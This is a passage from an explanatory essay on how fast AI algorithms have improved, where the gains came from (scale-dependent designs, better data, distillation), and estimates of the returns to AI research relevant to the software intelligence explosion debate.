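Within weeks of the first algorithm becoming public, other people had raised the saving in the exponent from 10^−13 to about 0.00302, which is worth about 1% at a billion samples. Yao and Liu (2026), with the help of OpenAI's Codex, then added another 0.0000000059 in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* by tightening the estimates around the same construction. They also calculated that the construction's central inequality stops holding less than a tenth of a billionth beyond their result, so there was almost nothing left to gain from it less than two months after the first algorithm became public.

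*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a different approach, published by OpenAI on 24 November, that raised the saving to almost one half. The result applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this problem, which counts steps that each form a weighted sum of two values already available. OpenAI proved that about n times the square root of log n steps are enough, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of log n, and that no linear circuit can use fewer. A computer has checked both proofs.

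The faster algorithm starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that Alman and Rao had also used. It processes many inputs together, uses a polynomial to compute nearly every output exactly, and then corrects the few that the polynomial gets wrong. The transform is a product of many simple operators, and the method saves work because the polynomial's degree grows only with the square root of their number. The proof of the lower limit shows that the Fourier transform cannot be rewritten as a simple pattern plus a small number of exceptions, which would be possible if a circuit for it had too few steps.

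At a billion samples, log n is 30 and its square root is about 5.5, so the most anyone could gain over the FFT, ignoring constant factors, is a factor of about 5.5. On the same basis, the step from the direct method to the FFT delivered about 25 of the 27.5 doublings of efficiency possible at this size. The people who thought the field was nearly exhausted were wrong about the theory but roughly right about the practical gains. Jones's formula has no ceiling, but here further effort can bring at most about two and a half more doublings.

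The lower bound applies to the number of steps, not to the time a real computer takes. As Maier points out, the model doesn't count moving data or reading memory, which dominate the running time of real FFT programs. Engineers may therefore still be able to speed up these programs by handling data and memory more efficiently, even after mathematicians can't reduce the number of steps any further.

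Experts can also estimate a floor that is too low. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) directly takes about n³ operations. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen showed how to do it in about n^2.81, and many theorists came to expect the exponent to fall eventually to 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in this. OpenAI reached an exponent of 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible.

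## How fast AI algorithms have improved and where the gains came from

Nobody has proved a minimum amount of compute for training a language model, as they have for computing a Fourier transform. The best evidence of how depleted the field of AI is therefore comes from past gains, which researchers usually express as *compute-equivalent gains*.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 2 × 10^21. The gain is 5. If a higher score takes the old method 10^24 FLOP and the new one 10^23, the gain at that score is 10, so the gain has to be stated for a particular compute budget. A method whose gain grows with training compute is called a *scale-dependent innovation*. Most published rates of progress are calculated as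 if every gain were a fixed multiplier.

### Four measured rates

Ho and colleagues estimated the eight-month halving time from the losses of 231 language models on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. A model's loss is lower when it predicts the next token better. They fitted a curve relating loss to the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and treated each passing year as equivalent to making every model somewhat larger and giving it somewhat more data. An eight-month halving time means almost a threefold gain in efficiency per year, and the 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data stop in 2023.

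The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate for later years in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability score, MIRI picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through those models. Across many scores, with models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. These scores also reflect post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

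These rates measure catch-up, because the line for each score starts only once a model has reached it, and later developers can then train on that model's outputs. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can't fully explain the fast rates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast improvement. Small samples can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

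Two other rates come from the prices people pay to run models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they kept only models that anyone can download and host, since competition should hold those prices close to the cost of the chips, and then divided out the fall in chip prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. Tadepalli gives the exact estimate as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

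In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls 13-fold a year. This fall reflects cheaper chips and changes in profit margins as well as better methods. The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this slowdown is partly commercial, because a company can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up. It may also reflect depletion, with the easiest savings found first.

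| Source | Years | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | about 3-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Training compute to match a score another model has already reached | 16- to 60-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Price of running an open model at a fixed score, after removing cheaper hardware | about 3-fold |
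| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Price of running the cheapest model at a fixed score | 13-fold |

Tadepalli pools the two threefold figures, which appear to confirm each other independently, but Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks they match by coincidence. Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them reach scores that used to require a large model. This explanation implies that the price decline would fade if the largest models stopped improving.

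Although the price of a given level of performance has fallen, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

Anson Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The statistics behind this range are shaky. For example, the 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Most of the evidence still points to a gain of several times a year.

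### Taking a modern model apart

If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both models are Transformers, and Ho finds it hard to see how the differences in their design could produce a gain that large.

The older estimate raises the same problem. Its eight-month halving time, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They ran experiments called ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach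 the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| The best schedule for changing the learning rate instead of the worst | less than 1.05 |

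These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 expected from multiplying the individual gains. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. The Transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage, compared with the 21.7-fold advantage expected from multiplying.

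They explain this with an analogy to cars. If a mechanic puts a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than a Model T did, because the engine doesn't fit the other parts. Judging by this test would exaggerate how much better engines have improved cars. The components of a modern model are also suited to each other, so removing one hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. Adding up the gains reported in individual papers would therefore overstate the total gains the field has found.

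Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other papers for changes they could not test: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined gain to about 76-fold, still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

### Gains that grow with compute

The gap is much smaller at larger scales. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers.

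Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, estimated at 1.9. Above the floor, the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is training compute. This small difference in exponents compounds, so lowering the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes an LSTM about 98 times as much compute and a Transformer about 27 times as much. The Transformer's compute advantage should therefore grow about 3.6-fold over that range, and in the experiments it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

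The Transformer made the curve steeper, but improvements to it since 2017 have mostly shifted the curve sideways. A Transformer with the four old components restored had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093.

Another scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Their rule was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. The old rule wasted little compute at the scales where Kaplan's team had tested it, but it wasted more as compute budgets rose.

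Extrapolating to the typical large training budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips over ten years. The total of 3,360 also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain the gap, as could many small improvements that the study left out.

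The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to the budgets in question. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017. Varying the difference between the exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the fitted curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

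The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, an optimizer that people long thought unsuitable for Transformers performed nearly as well as the preferred one when given the right settings. But an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in the sensitivity tests.

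### Faster than what?

Because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the baseline. If developers built the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increased the compute, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, by the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues. Its advantage over an ordinary dense Transformer would stay at a factor of about 2, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

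The growth in this example comes from using more compute with an existing idea, but an analyst who ignores scale dependence will record it as algorithmic progress. This is Byrnes's main objection to the eight-month halving time.

For the mining hypothesis, this means that a discovery's value can grow after it is made. The Transformer was more valuable in 2023 than in 2017, much as a deposit becomes more valuable when better machinery arrives. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow rapidly with very few new discoveries, as long as compute keeps growing. Attributing all of this growth to research effort overstates the returns to that effort.

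Compute also affects which ideas people find. A scale-dependent method may look mediocre in a small experiment, and some may even do worse than the old method until the compute budget is large enough. Byrnes suggests that the error in Kaplan's rule survived for two years partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because exposing it took a series of expensive runs. Researchers may have already tried some of the best remaining ideas at small scale and dropped them.

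It is less clear how much this undermines predictions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calls it only weak evidence against using past progress to infer future progress. If compute continues to grow as before, the old trend may well continue, although for a different reason than people thought. The reason would matter if compute stopped growing, because progress from new ideas would continue but the advantage of old ones would stop increasing.

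### Better data

Scale dependence doesn't explain all the gains. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before the essay appeared in February 2026, even though training compute didn't grow much. Ho considers better data a more likely cause.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

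The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a scrape of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. As an example of what such filtering leaves out, Millidge guesses in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Llama 2, a model from 2023, retains much more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does, but nobody wants that information or tests for it. Part of the gain from better data therefore comes from focusing training on useful skills. That part shows up on tests of those skills but might vanish on a test of how well a model predicts random web pages.

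Changing the text and the recipe together brought a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is only a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold, so in this experiment, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate ones. The yearly rate is about half the usual threefold estimate. Patel and Han give several reasons for the difference, including that their models were too small to benefit from many scale-dependent changes.

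Testing at small scale may also exaggerate the gains from better data. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from strict filtering, while a large one can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Patel and Han therefore don't conclude that work on model design was unimportant. Larger training runs tend to break down in new ways, and they think the main contribution of design work was to make those runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at fixed compute doesn't capture.

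Developers' spending fits the view that data matters. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. This spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves the laboratories.

Progress from data can run out more literally than progress from ideas. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and there's a limit to how much better selection from a fixed set of pages can help. New text from experts or other AI models could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

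### A few rich veins or many small finds

In the published record, most of the gains from model design seem to come from a few large advances. The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, and most of the individual refinements they tested gave gains of less than 1.5-fold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding by Ho and Arden Berg that later training models to reason at length before answering was as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, equivalent to roughly 10 times more training compute. It also made the models much more expensive to run.

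Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, as one might expect once researchers had worked through the consequences of a discovery as important as the Transformer. They found, if anything, a slight acceleration. This is weaker evidence against depletion than it seems, because their method would have counted the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress. It can't distinguish a steady flow of discoveries from a single discovery that became more useful as compute increased.

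Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models and says so, divides the gains into five groups:

- Apart from the Transformer and the tuning of its settings, changes to the core learning method have probably brought less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Some innovations let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers these important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineers keep adapting software to new chips. This can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but no chip can be more than 100% busy, so the savings from any one setup have a ceiling.
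- Better data has helped, including data that larger models produce for smaller ones.
- Reasoning, the use of images and training on human feedback changed what models can do, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture well.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. With about $73 of training, it matches GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that such a breakdown is possible. Without the hardware, they multiply to 100-fold over seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

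The best evidence for many small improvements comes from inside the industry. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements. Many give a gain of about 1.2-fold, some about 2-fold, and very occasionally one gives about 10-fold. Amodei guessed that together they added up to about a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes replies that seven years at that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, far more than the known changes in model design can explain.

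Byrnes suspects Amodei of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the compute figures already include the added chips. Byrnes's explanation is plausible, but Amodei can see unpublished methods and private data that Byrnes can't. Amodei may also have meant that the pace had only recently reached fourfold, in which case seven years at that rate is the wrong comparison.

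Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the work. Large changes in design have been rare, while developers seem to have made steadier progress in improving data and fitting software to chips. Many of the small improvements also have little value by themselves but allow a large one to keep producing gains. Without the fixes that keep big training runs stable, developers could not have reached the scale at which the Transformer's advantage became so large.

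### When everyone digs in the same place

A major breakthrough also changes what researchers work on next. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the leading keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a single keyword gets all of it. It stayed flat for decades, including after the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared. Over the same years, AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Of the nearly 919,000 moves between subfields that the researchers recorded since 1990, 54% were into AI.

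To track the supply of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as new when the noun first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as no longer in use after three years below that level. New ideas surged after AlexNet, the image-recognition model behind the 2012 breakthrough, and again after the Transformer, but the surge faded both times. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas in use to a new high, followed by a modest fall after AlexNet and a severe one after the Transformer. The number seems to be bending downward again since 2022, but Lu and colleagues caution that this period is too short for a firm conclusion. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

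Lu and colleagues use this to criticise the usual theory of depletion, which attributes the difficulty to the ideas themselves and considers only how many researchers there are. They argue that the difficulty also depends on how researchers are spread across approaches, since ten thousand people working on one approach don't search in ten thousand directions. In Jones's formula, part of this is duplication, or a lower λ, which researchers could reverse by spreading out again. But Lu and colleagues also think that crowding does lasting damage, because alternatives die out that someone might have combined into the next breakthrough. If Jones is right that ideas are like recipes, losing these alternatives would leave researchers with fewer ingredients to combine.

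Counting nouns is a crude test of this. Researchers can have new ideas without coining new words, and a word may disappear because everybody now takes the idea for granted. The study also doesn't measure how well any of the methods work. Algorithmic efficiency kept rising quickly while attention narrowed, so crowding has not yet visibly slowed progress by that measure.

If researchers are crowding too closely around the Transformer, scale dependence could keep the harm from showing for a long time. As long as compute keeps growing, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows too, so researchers working on it can keep reporting gains. A rival design that does better only at large scale would have few people working on it and would look unpromising in the small experiments they could run. Lu and colleagues may therefore be right that the field is neglecting its next breakthrough, even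 though the efficiency record shows no sign of it.

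## How steeply returns to AI research fall

The simplest way to estimate r, the returns to software research, is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Both rates are in log points a year (the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor), so efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year, and effort by about 2.4. At these rates efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and effort every 9.7 months, so each doubling of effort comes with 1.07 doublings of efficiency.

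The rate for effort is the average of growth in OpenAI's staff (2.3-fold a year) and growth in headcount at AI laboratories (2.4-fold), both since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The rate for efficiency is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running open models on GPQA Diamond (1.17 log points a year), and the other half is split equally among the pre-training of language models (0.99), image recognition (0.92), and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). Running costs get the most weight because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

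### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software, including computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, combined those results with other evidence into a single range. Davidson later used r = 1.2 in work with Tom Houlden. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models and a new one for computer vision.

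| Source | Software | r | Range | Data and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Full formula fitted to 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | One average growth rate, compared with the number of authors in the field |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Same |
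| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Same |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Same |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | Judgement based on several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Based on earlier computer-vision estimates |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | One average growth rate, compared with the number of papers |
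| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Same |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Average of four efficiency rates, divided by growth in staff |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test proposed changes on a shared platform, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests per day. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes such detailed records as unusual.

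The chess data also show that dividing efficiency growth by effort growth can give a badly wrong estimate of r. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so division gives an r of about 2.4, whereas fitting the whole formula gave 0.83. Division works only once efficiency and effort have settled into their long-run relationship, and the fitted value implies that Stockfish had not reached that point. With an r of 0.83, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19% a year if testing kept growing by 23%. Some of the past growth also came from a single jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. The fitted model treats such jumps as rare strokes of luck.

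Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other four kinds of software. The highest estimate in the table is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It relies on a paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get the same doubling time for the algorithms.

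With so little data, the result also depends on what the researchers assume beforehand. Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible values, centred on 1. Their final estimates were closer to 1 than simple division would give. For linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of numerical limits, the estimate was 1.08 instead of 1.51.

Eth and Davidson set their range by judgement. Besides the figures from Erdil and colleagues, they used a study of algorithms in general, in which the median rate of improvement was 28% a year for problems with large datasets. The numbers of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year, and together these rates suggest an r of 4. They then argued that such figures miss progress from methods applied after or alongside training and progress from entirely new capabilities, and that each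 might raise r by up to a factor of two. But they lowered their range to 0.5–2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing, partly because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

### What a value near 1 means

Efficiency and effort have both been growing severalfold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is not far from 1. Neither rate is known precisely, and Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from less than half the central estimate to more than twice it. Most of the ranges for r therefore include 1, but no law of research makes r tend towards that value.

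Ideas get harder to find whether the estimate is above or below 1, but how much harder varies widely across the ranges. At Tadepalli's central estimate, making AI ten times more efficient would take about 8.6 times as much research as people have done so far. It would take 2.5 times as much at the top of the range and about 170 times as much at the bottom.

Even this wide range excludes the values for transistor density (about 5) and crop yields (0.2 to 0.3). The comparison is loose, but ideas seem to deplete faster in AI than in chip-making, and more slowly than in crop-breeding.

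A low r can also come from duplication (a low λ) instead of depletion (a high β). For chess, Erdil and colleagues could estimate the two separately, and found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore speeds up progress by only 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows the growth from a given amount of testing by 28%. Depletion would look much more severe to someone who assumed no duplication. The same r would then require a β of about 1.2, which means each doubling of efficiency would slow growth by 57%.

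Nobody has precisely separated λ from β for language models. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from their history, but not either one by itself. In the US economy, productivity and the number of researchers have risen so closely together that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. AI laboratories could be using up good ideas quickly, or using them up slowly while repeating each other's work. More sharing between laboratories would help much more in the second case.

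### What counts as effort

Researchers disagree about both what to count as effort and how fast efficiency has grown. This table shows how Tadepalli's estimate changes when one of the two rates changes. The values of r are calculated by dividing figures Tadepalli reports.

| Choice of data | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | Effort growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
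| Efficiency from running costs only | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Efficiency from gains that don't depend on scale only | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Effort including compute for experiments | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Effort as research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

Staff at the leading laboratories has grown much faster than staff across the sector, partly because a small group can multiply in size more easily than a large one. Counting only the leading laboratories' staff makes sense if most useful ideas come from them, while counting staff across the sector makes sense if ideas come from everywhere. The choice changes the estimate of r by a factor of four.

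Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort. If a laboratory's newest employees contribute less than its early ones did, effort has grown more slowly than staff and the true r is higher. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research during the period studied. If that share was instead large and growing, effort grew faster than headcount and the true r is lower.

Leaving experiments out of the measure of research effort makes r look higher, because laboratories' spending on compute has grown faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 for language models by counting papers, but also proposed measuring effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points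 a year, r is about 0.96, about half the estimate from papers.

Those weights are uncertain too, because nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four laboratories. Their answer depends on whether they count all research compute or only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

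The periods don't match either. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, the running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the three training measures go back to 2012. The mismatch matters more because hiring at AI companies sped up after ChatGPT. Under Jones's formula, progress responds only gradually to faster growth in effort, so dividing by the new, faster rate too early makes r look lower than it is.

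Fields also borrow ideas from each other. Residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a network, are a standard part of language models, but Ho and Whitfill note that they owe a lot to work in computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research that OpenAI has used. Effort outside the leading laboratories has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. How much to include is unclear, because most papers on computer vision did not improve language models, and some academic ideas may not work in the largest models.

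Bloom and colleagues had the same problem outside AI. They left a long record of the falling price of light out of their study because the fall depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to count all of it.

Another difficulty is that effort may respond to progress. People may join a field because it is full of easy discoveries, or companies may spend more because the easy ones have run out. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for this in their analysis of chess, and they warn that it could bias the result in either direction.

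A poor measure of research effort can leave an estimate of returns with almost no support. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole US economy, they could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It is likelier that the measure is poor or the data too few than that research really has no effect. In computer chess, they found clearer evidence that more testing brings more progress, perhaps because the tests are closely tied to the program they improve.

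### How much of the gain comes from growing compute

The lowest value of r in the table above, 0.10, comes from counting only the gains that don't depend on scale. Some critics think the published estimates should be lowered at least part of the way toward this value, because research with a fixed amount of compute would not benefit from the growing value of scale-dependent discoveries.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains the objection with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If developers discover it while their runs are small and then scale up, anyone who measures the gain afterwards will find a factor of 4. If compute had stayed fixed, the gain would have stayed near 1.1.

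Davidson accepts that this lowers r but expects the correction to be small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In another invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with improved algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It knows how performance improves with compute under the 2025 algorithms, and calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The measured gain from better algorithms is therefore about 3.3-fold.

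To remove the effect of growing compute, the company can use the 2026 algorithms to train another model with only the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. In log points, that is about three-quarters of the original gain, so an estimate of r based on the original would need to fall by about a quarter.

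A correction of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it could matter for whether r is above 1, since it would lower an estimate of 1.07 to about 0.81. Tadepalli's estimate probably needs a smaller correction because it already gives some weight to gains that don't depend on scale.

Frequent comparisons help because both models contain the older discoveries. The Transformer becomes more valuable as compute grows, but the models of 2025 and 2026 both use it, so most of that increase cancels out. Only the newest ideas can inflate the measured gain, and compute has grown little since their discovery. According to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a threefold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.5, while a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 15.

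Davidson's reply is more convincing for companies' internal figures than for the published estimates, several of which rely on trends over a decade or more. The method can matter a lot, as in image recognition, where Eth and Davidson report two measurements of training efficiency. Epoch AI averaged over many levels of performance and found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level and found 16 months. A fixed target leaves less room for growing compute to inflate the gain. Using the slower rate in Erdil and colleagues' estimate would lower r from 1.44 to about 0.8, although the two measurements cover different years.

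Retraining at the older scale would show how large the correction should be for language models, but it wouldn't exactly reproduce research with fixed compute. The researchers of 2026 were looking for ideas that work at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With no larger runs to prepare for, they might have found more improvements at 10^25, in which case the retest would understate r. But Eth and Davidson also suggest that each increase in scale makes new, easy discoveries possible. With fixed compute, researchers would keep searching at a scale where others had already made the easy discoveries, and r could fall further over time.

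In Davidson's example, the retest would take a third of the new model's compute, so a large company could run it. Few others could, and they wouldn't have the algorithms. Davidson therefore asks companies to publish these comparisons, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues for this.

### Papers and careers

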